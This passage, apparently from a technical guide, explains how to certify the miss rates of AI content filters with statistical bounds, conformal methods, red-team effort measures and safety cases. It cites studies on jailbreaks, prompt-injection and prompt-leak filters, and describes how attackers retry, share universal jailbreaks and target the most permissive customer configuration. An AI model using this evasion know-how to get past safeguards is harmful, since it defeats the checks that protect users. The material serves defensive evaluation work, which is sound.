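Prompt thresholds need more care because a stricter prompt filter, although it also only adds blocks, changes which drafts reach the reply filter. Suppose the reply filter catches 950 of 1,000 harmful drafts, and a stricter prompt setting then stops 500 of the requests behind those 950. The reply filter now receives 500 harmful drafts and still misses 50, so its miss rate rises from 5% to 10%, although users receive no more harm than before. For prompt settings, the provider should therefore bound the residual rate instead of the miss rate. Even that bound fails if blocked users rephrase their requests.

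The argument does not work for rewritten policies. Even if the only change is an added prohibition, the filter may release drafts that it blocked under the old policy, because a language model reads all the rules together.

The argument also does not hold when the traffic differs. In an earlier example, a filter with unchanged settings missed 2.9% of harmful items on a benchmark and 12.4% on the health service. A strict setting on the health service could easily miss a larger share of harmful items than a permissive one did on the benchmark.

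### Choosing a threshold from the results

An operator usually wants the most permissive threshold that meets its limit, and must use the test results to find it. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) proved in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* that this choice needs no correction for testing many thresholds if relaxing the threshold can only increase the error. The tester starts at the strictest threshold, computes an upper bound on the error at each one in turn, and stops before the first whose bound exceeds the limit. To accept any threshold whose true error exceeds the limit, the tester would first have to accept the strictest such threshold, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

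On 300 harmful drafts, the filter from the previous section might give these results.

| Threshold | Misses | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 7.6% |
| 0.7 | 60 | About 24% |

With the health service's 10% limit for minor harm, the tester can certify 0.5 and must stop there. Bates and colleagues advise using the exact binomial bound when each result is either a miss or a catch. General formulas can give much looser bounds. After 59 clean drafts, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of values between 0 and 1, gives an upper bound of 15.9%, compared with 5% from the exact method.

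Conformal risk control needs fewer drafts but gives a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that, for a filter's misses, selects the most permissive threshold at which

(misses + 1) ÷ (drafts + 1) ≤ limit.

With a limit of 5%, 19 harmful drafts are enough, since 1 ÷ (19 + 1) = 5%. The tester picks the most permissive threshold at which the filter catches all 19.

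The guarantee limits only the average miss rate over all the samples the tester might have drawn. If the filter's scores are finely graded, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold is above 5% in 38% (0.95¹⁹) of such tests and above 10% in 14% of them. An experiment in *Conformal Risk Control* set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that an image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have exceeded the limit.

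If a provider set the threshold for each of 100 customers using 19 of that customer's drafts, it could expect an average miss rate of about 5%, but about 38 customers would have a rate above 5%. That average may be an acceptable target for the provider's whole business, but it is a poor basis for a certificate that a single customer will rely on.

Conformal risk control can also fail completely if a stricter setting sometimes releases a draft that a looser one blocks. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average error can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the limit. They fix this by counting a draft as missed at a given setting if that setting or any stricter one misses it. This restores the guarantee, but the result is very cautious unless such reversals are rare. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this fix with one that adjusts the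 average error instead of each item's result. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on a more general property, stability, which roughly means that one extra item has little effect on the outcome. Errors that never fall as the setting is relaxed ensure stability, but other conditions could too.

The same approach can limit over-blocking. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) calibrated language models that screen emails for phishing. With Claude Sonnet 4, the share of legitimate emails that the model flagged fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of phishing emails it missed rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. A guarantee on one kind of error therefore does not limit the other. The models also returned only 10 or 11 distinct scores, which left few thresholds to choose from, and a filter that reports only a handful of severity levels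 leaves even fewer.

### Testing a fixed list of configurations

Configurations that differ in their categories or written rules have no natural order from strict to permissive. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) separately tests, for each configuration, the hypothesis that its miss rate is above the limit. The tester calculates the probability of seeing so few misses if the miss rate were exactly at the limit, and certifies the configuration if that probability is small enough.

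The simplest way to allow for many hypotheses is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among them. For 30 configurations and 95% confidence overall, each configuration may use 0.05 ÷ 30, or about 0.17%. A clean result then certifies a miss rate below 5% only if

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 ÷ 30,

which requires 125 harmful drafts instead of the 59 needed for one configuration.

| Configurations on the list | Harmful drafts needed without a miss |
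|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 30 | 125 |
| 81 | 145 |
| 1,000 | 194 |
| 6,561 | 230 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of configurations adds only about 45 drafts. All the configurations can share the same drafts, so the provider needs labels for only 125 drafts to test 30 configurations, whereas separate tests would take 30 × 59 = 1,770. The correction is valid even when the results are strongly correlated, as they will be if the configurations are similar.

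Mistakes and stricter limits increase the number of drafts needed. With 30 configurations on the list, one that misses a single draft needs 170 drafts for the same certificate. A limit of 1% requires 637 drafts without a miss, compared with 299 if only one configuration were on the list. The health service produces about 100 severe drafts a month, so collecting 637 would take more than six months.

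With 95% confidence, every configuration that passes meets the limit. The provider can therefore choose any of them, and may use the same data to find the one with the fewest over-blocks. This does not weaken the claim about misses, but the provider needs fresh harmless drafts to estimate the chosen configuration's over-block rate. It is possible that no configuration will pass.

A provider that can rank its configurations beforehand may need no correction. In fixed-sequence testing, the tester starts with the configuration most likely to pass, tests each one at the full 5% error level, and stops at the first failure. Suppose the provider ranks 30 configurations and runs them on 59 drafts. If the first 12 are clean and the thirteenth misses a draft, the provider can certify only those 12, even if the fourteenth is also clean. The method remains valid if the ranking turns out to be wrong,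 as long as the tester fixes the order before seeing the results, but a poor ranking may stop the test early.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to prompts for ordinary language-model tasks. Its method selects prompts by an upper bound on their risk, because a prompt that performs well on average can still produce very poor answers for some users.

### Searching for a policy that passes

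Many operators write a policy, see which drafts it misses, rewrite it, and run the same drafts again, rather than starting with a fixed list of configurations. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that repeatedly using a holdout set, the data kept back for checking, can easily lead to overfitting, where a result holds for that data but not for new data.

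Using fresh drafts for every version avoids the problem, but twenty versions at 59 harmful drafts each would take 1,180. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, offer an alternative called Guess and Check. The analyst makes an estimate from one part of the data, and a program compares it with the holdout. If the estimate passes, the analyst learns only that it passed. If it fails, the program returns a rounded answer from the holdout and makes later checks stricter. The analyst can keep reusing the holdout as long as most estimates pass.

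In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to content filters. Their filter is a general language model with a written policy that tells it to answer "block" or "allow". They look for the policy that allows as much harmless text as possible while keeping the miss rate below a limit with 90% confidence.

The first procedure, CPS, has a program write 20 policies using only training data. It then tests all 20 on separate certification data with Learn-then-Test and a Bonferroni correction, and picks the certified policy that blocks the fewest harmless items.

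The other procedure, CRISP, uses test results to guide its search. In each of 20 rounds, a language model rewrites up to two policies: one that has passed, to reduce over-blocking, and one that has not, to reduce misses. The model is given examples only from the training data. CRISP gets information about the harmful certification data through Guess and Check, and stops if it has used up the permitted error.

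Jawad and colleagues used four datasets and kept 20% of each for training, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test.

| Dataset | What the filter should block | Harmful items for certification | Harmful items in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in outside text | 903 | 294 |
| Deepset | Direct attempts to override the system's instructions | 149 | 55 |
| SPL | Replies that leak a confidential system prompt | 140 | 52 |
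| SID | Replies that disclose private information | 889 | 306 |

They tried limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on BIPIA and Deepset, with two OpenAI models as the filter. Each cell below gives the miss rate and then the over-block rate in the final test.

| Model and limit | BIPIA, CPS | BIPIA, CRISP | Deepset, CPS | Deepset, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 10% | 6% / 16% | 2% / 42% | None certified | 2% / 17% |
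| gpt-4o-mini, 20% | 12% / 14% | 11% / 14% | 5% / 3% | 13% / 5% |
| gpt-4o-mini, 30% | 25% / 12% | 20% / 14% | 16% / 4% | 11% / 4% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 10% | None certified | 1% / 22% | None certified | 4% / 6% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 20% | None certified | 14% / 15% | 9% / 1% | 5% / 1% |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 30% | 17% / 14% | 18% / 11% | 15% / 0% | 9% / 0% |

Every certified policy stayed within its limit. For comparison, the starting policy missed 60% of the BIPIA attacks with gpt-4o-mini and 38% with gpt-5.4-mini. Google's Model Armor missed 94%. PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect such attacks, missed 15% and had an over-block rate of 14%.

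CPS could not certify any policy in 4 of the 12 cases. On Deepset, the small sample made the 10% limit hard to meet. With 149 attacks and 20 candidates, a policy could miss at most 5 attacks (3.4%) and still pass. Sample size was less of a problem on BIPIA, where gpt-5.4-mini failed even at the 20% limit. That failure implies that each of the 20 policies missed more than about 16% of the attacks. More test data would not have helped much, because the search had not produced a good enough policy.

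CRISP certified a policy in all 12 cases, but some of these policies blocked a lot of text. At the 10% limit on BIPIA, the gpt-4o-mini policy blocked 42% of harmless texts. When CPS found a policy, it was often about as good as CRISP's, so the main advantage of CRISP's adaptive search was that it found a policy in every case.

For leaked prompts and private information, the researchers used only gpt-5.4-mini and a limit of 30%. CPS missed 21% of the leaks and 15% of the disclosures, while CRISP missed 8% and 22%. All four miss rates are within the limit. But an ordinary prompt optimiser with no guarantee missed only 6% of the leaks and blocked 35% of harmless replies, compared with 40% for CRISP, so a certified policy isn't necessarily better than an uncertified one.

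One split of the data tests a limit only once, so Jawad and colleagues repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 new splits of BIPIA with gpt-4o-mini. At the 20% limit, CRISP certified a policy in 49 splits, and all 49 policies met the limit in the final test. At the 30% limit, it certified a policy in all 50 splits, and all 50 met the limit. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the limits, so the method seems cautious. However, the splits came from one pool of attacks and shared many items, so they don't show how a certified policy would perform against a new kind of attack.

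The researchers also tested the filter against an attacker who can try again. They took 30 attacks from BIPIA, prepared many variants of each, and counted an attack as successful if the filter allowed any variant. With up to 100 attempts, the CRISP policy for the 10% limit let through at most 7% of the attacks, while a policy from an ordinary optimiser let through 80% within 40 attempts. However, 7% of 30 attacks is only 2, which is compatible with a true rate of nearly 20%. This CRISP policy was also the one that blocked 42% of harmless texts. Jawad and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover repeated attempts.

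The guarantee also lapses if the mix of attacks or the underlying model changes. Its limits of 10% to 30% are far above the 1% the health service allows for severe harm. To certify 1% with 20 candidate policies at the same 90% confidence, CPS would need 528 harmful items without a miss. The method covers only one limit on misses, so an operator with separate limits for dangerous doses and withheld emergency advice would need to extend it.

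### When the filter scores its own success

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies settings that control how a language model writes its reply. A guardrail model checks the reply one claim at a time. If it rates a claim as too risky, the system goes back and rewrites it. One setting determines how readily the system does this.

C-SafeGen can either give an upper bound on the risk of one configuration or use the Learn-then-Test approach to find a set of configurations that all meet a risk limit. Kang and colleagues tested it on harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added text designed to defeat the model's safety training. At a limit of 10%, the measured risk was below the limit for every certified configuration, and it fell as the system rewrote more readily.

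But the measured risk is the guardrail's estimate of how likely a reply is to be unsafe. If the guardrail does not detect wrong doses, it will score them as low risk, and C-SafeGen will certify a model that produces them. The method also partly guarantees a good result, because the system keeps rewriting until the guardrail's score improves and then uses a guardrail's score to measure success. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the classifier. A tester could make the bound apply to harm itself by using the same statistics with human labels.

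The theorem for one configuration also claims more than its proof supports. As written, it limits the risk of an individual reply with high probability, but the proof limits only the average risk over replies. A configuration with an average risk of 5% may still produce some replies with a risk near 100%.

### When no setting can pass

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, examines when such methods can succeed. He studied structured generation, in which a model extracts names from a text, fills in a data format, answers a factual question or picks a category. The system may withhold an answer when its confidence is low. His experiments did not include content filters.

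If the model's error rate is above the limit, it has to withhold some answers, however well its confidence score works. The best it can do is withhold only wrong ones, which gives

share withheld ≥ (error rate − limit) ÷ (1 − limit).

A model with an error rate of 24% must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to keep the error rate among the rest within a 10% limit. On one set of factual questions, the models' average error rate was 80%, so they had to withhold at least 78% of their answers on average to meet the same limit.

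Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit, with limits of up to 20%. Depending on the statistical bound, he could certify 51, 72 or 80 of them, at most 11.2%. None of the certified combinations broke its limit in the main test. Most combinations could not be certified, so a provider may find no acceptable setting even with a sound method and plenty of data.

For a filter, withholding an answer means blocking a draft. The health service drafts 1,000 harmful replies per million exchanges. If it wants no more than 1 in 20,000 delivered replies to be harmful, Kotte's formula gives a minimum of 950 blocked drafts. Its filter already blocks 10,940, well above that minimum. The service is limited instead by the filter's scores, which do not separate harmful drafts from harmless ones well enough.

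His tests on new data are a clearer warning for providers. He calibrated the threshold on one dataset and used it on another, and the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 trials. Adjusting the threshold as errors appeared did not reduce that number. The tests were severe because the models' error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%. Two customers of one filter may differ less than these datasets did. A monitor that was given the correct answer for every item, including those it withheld, never exceeded the limit. A live filter rarely gets those answers, because someone would have to label every draft.

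### What a pooled rate hides

A provider could avoid separate tests by drawing one random sample from all its customers' traffic. The resulting bound would be valid for the traffic as a whole but could conceal a very bad result for one customer. Suppose 100 customers have equal traffic. For 99 of them the filter lets through 10 harmful replies per million exchanges, and for the other one it lets through 1,000. The pooled rate is

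(99 × 10 + 1 × 1,000) ÷ 100 = 19.9 per million.

A certificate for "fewer than 20 per million" would be true of the pool even though one customer's users received harmful replies at a rate of 1,000 per million. If that customer had only 0.1% of the traffic, the pooled rate would be about 11 per million, and the problem would be even harder to detect. With 100 customers that have equal traffic, a pooled bound of 20 per million guarantees only that no customer's rate is above 2,000 per million.

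Customers with different traffic cannot share drafts, so each bound needs its own sample. To show that each of 100 customers has a miss rate below 5%, the provider needs to test 59 harmful drafts from each, or 5,900 in total, with no misses. A filter whose miss rate is in fact above the limit then has a 5% chance of being certified. To claim with 95% confidence that all 100 certificates are correct, the provider needs 149 such drafts from each customer, or 14,900 in total. A customer who cares only about its own service can rely on the smaller test, provided that the provider reports the customers who failed as well as those who passed.

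The provider could group customers by subject and language to reduce the work, but each group's average can hide an outlier in the same way. It could also look for outliers directly by labelling 3,000 random exchanges from each of the 100 customers, though this would still take 300,000 labels. It would have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful reply in the sample from the customer with 1,000 per million. About three of the other 99 samples would also contain one by chance, and the provider could then test every customer with a harmful reply more thoroughly.

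## Testing against deliberate attempts to pass the filter

A miss rate describes drafts drawn at random, but people who want to get past a filter choose what to send, see whether the filter blocked it, and try again. If the health service's filter misses 5% of harmful drafts and an attacker makes 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%.

Real tries are not independent, so the true chance may be lower or higher. If the filter always misses the same 5% of requests and always catches the rest, sending one request 20 times works no better than sending it once. But attackers learn from being blocked. If each failure raised the chance of the next try by one percentage point, from 5% on the first to 24% on the twentieth, the chance of at least one success would be 96%. A method that has worked once will probably work again, for the person who found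 it and for anyone they tell. A tester therefore cannot calculate an attacker's chance of success from the miss rate.

### Effort as a measure

The tester can instead measure how much time, skill and money an attacker needs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, counts hours of expert work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares how long it took to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes on one system, using a weakness that was already public, and over 7 hours on the other, which required a new method. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so testing only whether anyone could get through would not have distinguished the two.

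AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, but automation can make such figures obsolete. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The technique could replace much of the expert's time with computing.

Seven hours would deter someone who is merely curious, but not someone prepared to spend months on a plan. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* therefore presents one way for a developer to set a threshold for such measurements that corresponds to a level of risk. AISI developed the method with several other organisations.

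### From hours of effort to remaining risk

That answer is a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer protects the assistant with safety training, filters on prompts and replies, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and daily repairs. The developer then has to show that the assistant adds less than a stated amount of expected harm.

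The argument builds on five steps in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI recommends that outside parties gather or assess the evidence.

In the example, experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain answers to these requests, in any order and with any wording. Each answer gets a score between 0 (useless) and 1 (as helpful as the answer from the same model without safeguards). For each team member, the developer plots the requests fulfilled against the hours spent, which gives a "safeguard evasion cost" curve. Bans would interrupt the search for weaknesses, so the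 main test replaces them with a time penalty, based on how long a second team takes to get round the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.

The uplift model converts these curves into an estimate of harm. For any version of the assistant,

annual risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success.

The average is over the different amounts of time people are willing to spend. Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. Safeguards reduce uplift by delaying attackers. If a task takes 10 hours without safeguards and getting past them takes another 10, an attacker needs 20 hours to reach the same chance of success.

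Suppose 100 people a year try to produce false medical evidence for insurance claims, a task that takes many requests, and each success costs an insurer $10,000. With the health service's filter on, they spend an hour getting past it for every hour they spend producing the evidence.

| Hours a person will spend | People per year | Chance without the assistant | With the assistant, unfiltered | With the assistant, filtered |
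|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| 20 | 30 | 5% | 25% | 10% |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Expected successes | | 3.7 | 18.5 | 7.9 |

The filtered assistant adds 4.2 successful frauds a year, or $42,000 in damage, while the unfiltered one adds 14.8, or $148,000. Unlike a miss rate, this figure measures harm, and the operator can compare it with a limit. (In the paper, the formula for risk without an assistant contains the success curve for the unfiltered assistant. This must be a slip, since it would usually make the uplift negative.)

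### How far the estimate can be trusted

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false but say that all can be made conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. If the assistant's usefulness attracted another 100 fraudsters with the same habits, there would be 15.8 successes a year with the filtered service, and the uplift would be 12.1 instead of 4.2.

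Another assumption is that people make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. In practice, they would give up on the assistant if getting past the filter took too long. Suppose each hour of useful help required nine more hours of getting past the filter. Someone with 10 hours would get only one hour of help, and the formula could give them a lower chance of success than they would have had without the assistant. It would then count frauds that people could have committed unaided as prevented by the filter. A developer can avoid this by using whichever chance is higher, with the assistant or without it.

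The model also treats attempts as independent, although attackers can share what they find. Suppose each person independently has a 0.5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within a month. A red team of ten will find one about 5% of the time, but a thousand users will find one 99% of the time. A red team more skilled than the average attacker does not remove this problem, because one successful user can share the jailbreak with all the others.

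The imagined developer deals with this by continuing the tests after release. The red team searches the internet for new methods, and the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets if their price falls to what a novice might pay. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless, and the risk crossed the limit after three months. But the parameters were only examples, and the simulation assumed that the jailbreak would not attract more attempts.

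A month is short enough for a repair only because the safety case concerns slow projects, defining an attempt as more than two weeks of work by a novice with less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues say that such a case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. At the health service, a person seeking a lethal dose needs one reply, so a delay of a few hours or a repair the next month offers little protection. The operator could still measure the effort needed to obtain that reply, but the uplift model would estimate the harm poorly.

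### A campaign as one trial

When an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, they have run one trial, which Kaur calls a campaign. A second campaign must use a different person or random seed and no information from the first. Counting each prompt as a trial makes the sample look a hundred times larger than it is.

Counting campaigns makes upper bounds much weaker. After five failed campaigns, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 45%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 failed campaigns, just as it took 59 clean drafts to bound the miss rate.

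A few campaigns can still be strong evidence if they would probably have defeated a bad filter. With the success rates from Kaur's earlier illustration, 0.9 against an unacceptable system and 0.1 against an acceptable one, the likelihood ratio for a failed campaign is

(1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1/9.

One failed campaign reduces the odds that the system is unacceptable to 1/9 of their starting value. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits, where each bit halves the odds. Two failed campaigns reduce the odds to 1/81 of their starting value and three to 1/729, so three would satisfy an operator who requires a ratio of 1/100.

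The value of 0.9 has to come from a positive control, which tests the red team against a filter known to be weak. If the team cannot get past that filter, its failure against the live one may reflect only its own lack of skill. The control could be the current filter with a rule removed, as in the dose example, or an older version. It should be about as weak as the operator fears the live filter is, because testing against a filter that is switched off would greatly overstate the team's chance of getting past one that is merely poor.

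Testing the control takes many campaigns too. If 9 out of 10 succeed, the 95% lower bound on the success rate is only 61%. If we use 0.61 instead of 0.9, a failed campaign provides about 1.2 bits of evidence. The 0.1 is even harder to measure, because doing so requires a filter known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for it, which is cautious because it understates the evidence.

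The team must also follow the same procedure against the control and the live filter. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much the instructions matter. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, then took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them to name different harms in more or less detail. An automated attacker used the 45 resulting versions to make 22,500 attacks on five language models.

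Instructions that described the harm very broadly or very specifically led to more successful attacks than those in between. Including examples was associated with more successful attacks, while including definitions of harm was associated with fewer. The experiment tested models rather than separate filters, and human red-teamers may respond differently. Even so, if a team received better instructions for attacking the control than for attacking the live filter, the live filter could look stronger than it is. Feffer and colleagues argue that results cannot be interpreted without the instructions that produced them.

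### What developers' red teams have found

The most detailed results published in 2026 come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It compares four filter systems that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had to find a single method that drew detailed answers to eight target questions. A language model scored the answers against a list of criteria. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers to more than five of the questions scored at least half as high as those of a model without safeguards.

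| Filter system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Judges each reply together with its prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, stronger second check | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Participants reported that the four methods that fully defeated the previous generation took an average of 27 hours each. The one that defeated the second system took 100 hours. The production version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts to defeat it, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. It refused 0.05% of queries in real traffic, compared with 0.073% for the previous generation, so its resistance did not come from blocking more queries.

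The table is weaker evidence of steady improvement than the number of attempts implies. The previous generation is a rough positive control, because a similar procedure defeated it. At its rate of 4 complete successes in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.1 successes on average and none about 32% of the time. Even if the alternative to that rate is a perfect filter, finding none provides only about 1.6 bits of evidence, half as much as one of Kaur's illustrative campaigns. This calculation also assumes that the attempts were independent, but participants made about 114 per hour, so many were probably small changes to earlier ones.

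Counting campaigns leads to a similar conclusion. If the 1,736 hours had been 58 separate 30-hour campaigns, finding no universal jailbreak would still be compatible with a 5% chance of success per campaign. At that rate, twenty independent attackers who each spent 30 hours would have a 64% chance of finding at least one.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty's clean result therefore applies only to the people it attracted and the tools they used. The systems protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed for the third one, so small differences between the rows may not mean much. All the paper's authors work at Anthropic, although outside organisations, including AISI, tested various versions of the system.

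OpenAI has also run bounties on biological risks. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from April to June and covered the model only in the desktop version of its coding tool, Codex. It offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), announced in July, turned this into an ongoing private programme covering GPT-5.5 and later models, and raised the reward to $50,000.

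The reward a developer offers for a method does not measure how much work it takes to find one. To judge the filter's strength, a reader would also need to know how many people tried, how many hours they spent and how many succeeded. A strict definition of success also leaves out harm that matters in other settings. A method that answers only one of the five questions might earn a smaller award but would not count as universal, even though one dangerous answer is enough to cause harm in a health service.

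### When the customer relaxes the filter

If a customer only raises a score threshold, any attack that gets past the default setting will also get past the relaxed one, and some attacks that the default blocks may succeed too. If a red team needs thirty hours to beat the default setting, beating the relaxed one should take no longer and might take ten minutes. As with ordinary tests, the provider's red team should therefore attack the most permissive threshold that customers can choose.

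Relaxing the filter also undermines the safety case. Clymer and colleagues require the safeguards in the test to be no stronger than those in use. They also argue that the safeguards will stay in place because nobody outside the developer seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. But customers of a configurable filter may have both. In the insurance example, a relaxed filter would allow between 7.9 and 18.5 successful frauds a year, and testing the default setting could not narrow that range.

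Account bans may not carry over either. If the health service does not require users to log in, it has no accounts to ban. The provider's tests, which added a time penalty for bans, would then overstate the effort an attacker needs.

Attackers can also choose which customer's service to attack. Suppose 99 of a provider's customers have filters that take 30 hours to defeat and one has a filter that takes 10 minutes. If all the services use the same model and are open to the public, an attacker seeking information that any of them could supply needs only 10 minutes, plus the time to find the weak filter. The average across customers, about 29.7 hours, is a very poor measure of the effort an attacker needs. The provider could limit its most permissive settings to services with verified users, such as pharmacists, but it would have to test how easily an outsider can get an account.

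The subject of a request can affect how hard a filter is to defeat as much as the setting does. AISI found that the same model could take much more expert time to defeat on biological misuse than on other harmful requests, partly because some safeguards cover only one category. Developers' bounties concentrate on weapons, so their results are weak evidence of how well a filter handles requests for lethal doses or false medical evidence. The operator has to run its own attack campaigns on those subjects, in the configuration its users will face. It can begin by asking the provider to replay known successful attacks against that configuration after every change. This takes little effort and quickly exposes old weaknesses, but someone still has to search for new ones.

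## Issuing a certificate and keeping it valid

By now the operator of the health service may have a hazard analysis, a labelled sample, several upper bounds and a red team's report, but it still needs an argument that connects them to the decision to run the service. A safety case, which the previous section applied to misuse, can also provide this argument for ordinary traffic. For each hazard, the operator writes down a claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions that link the two, and the events that would invalidate the claim.

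### A claim for each hazard

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | What ends the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter misses fewer than 1% of severe drafts | 299 severe drafts, none missed | Future severe drafts resemble these | A new model, classifier, configuration or group of users |
| The filter misses fewer than 10% of drafts with minor harm | 29 such drafts, none missed | Labellers applied the operator's policy correctly | The same changes, or a new definition of harm |
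| The filter withholds fewer than 0.2% of urgent answers | 1,497 urgent answers, none withheld | Labellers recognised the urgent questions | The same changes, including a stricter threshold |
| No draft reaches a user unchecked | A trial in which staff disable the filter | A real outage looks like the trial | A change to the application |
| The configuration on file is in force | Daily prompts that only this configuration blocks | No request overrides it | A new configuration or a new way to select one |

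The limits in the first three rows come from the operator's hazard analysis. The last two rows contain no rates, but the first three depend on them. If someone attaches a relaxed configuration to the public service, the result from the 299 clean drafts applies to a filter that is no longer in use.

The operator has to compute each bound at about 98.3% confidence to have 95% confidence in all three together. The tests then need 408 severe drafts, 39 drafts with minor harm and 2,046 urgent answers, again without an error.

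A reviewer should look for ways a claim could be false even though its evidence is genuine. For example, suppose none of the severe drafts used in testing was in Polish. The operator can test Polish drafts, exclude Polish from the claim or stop answering in Polish. Only mentioning the gap in an appendix would leave the claim broader than its evidence.

### A sample certificate

One hazard is narrow enough to measure on real traffic. Say that the model drafts 6,000 replies a month that give a medicine dose for a child, and that 60 of those doses are dangerous. At one draft a minute, a pharmacist can read them all in 100 hours. The operator could then issue this certificate:

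> In September 2026, two pharmacists independently read all 6,000 drafts in which the service's model (Model A, release 4.2) gave a medicine dose for a child. Under the operator's dosing policy of 1 August, they judged 60 of the doses dangerous, each in a reply to a different user. The reply filter (Filter B, classifier release 7) ran configuration "public-12" throughout and blocked all 60. For English-language traffic like September's, the filter misses fewer than 4.9% of dangerous doses for children, with 95% confidence. This bound does not cover outages, other kinds of harm or deliberate attempts to get past the filter. The certificate expires on 31 December 2026, or earlier if the model, classifier, configuration, policy, languages or user group changes.

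The operator should attach a full copy of the configuration, because someone could edit "public-12" without renaming it. If the provider does not disclose a classifier version, the certificate should record this and give the test date instead.

The pharmacists read every relevant draft from September and, as far as they could tell, the filter missed no dangerous doses, so the miss rate for that month needs no estimate. The 4.9% is a bound for other months, and it treats the 60 dangerous doses as a random draw from those the model would write in similar traffic. The expiry date is a judgement about how long the operator is willing to risk an unnoticed change, and is not based on a similar calculation.

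At 60 dangerous doses a month, a filter that misses 4.9% of them would still let through about three. The operator tolerates only one severe reply a month of any kind, so this certificate doesn't show that the service meets its limit. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 dangerous doses without a miss, or five months of traffic, and the filter would have to stay the same throughout. If the provider updates the classifier every three months, the operator can collect only about 180 doses for each release, so it can't get the bound below about 1.7%.

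It could combine evidence from several releases, but only by assuming that the updates did not make the filter worse. It could also stop the model from giving doses for children and show a table approved by pharmacists instead. That removes most of the hazard, and an error in a fixed table is much easier to find than an error somewhere among a million generated replies.

### Who can vouch for what

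The provider knows how it trained the classifier, when it changed the classifier and how the classifier performed in internal tests, but what providers publish is usually too vague for a certificate. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), AWS claims that its filters help block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. A certificate needs an upper bound on the miss rate, but "up to 88%" implies only a lower bound of 12%.

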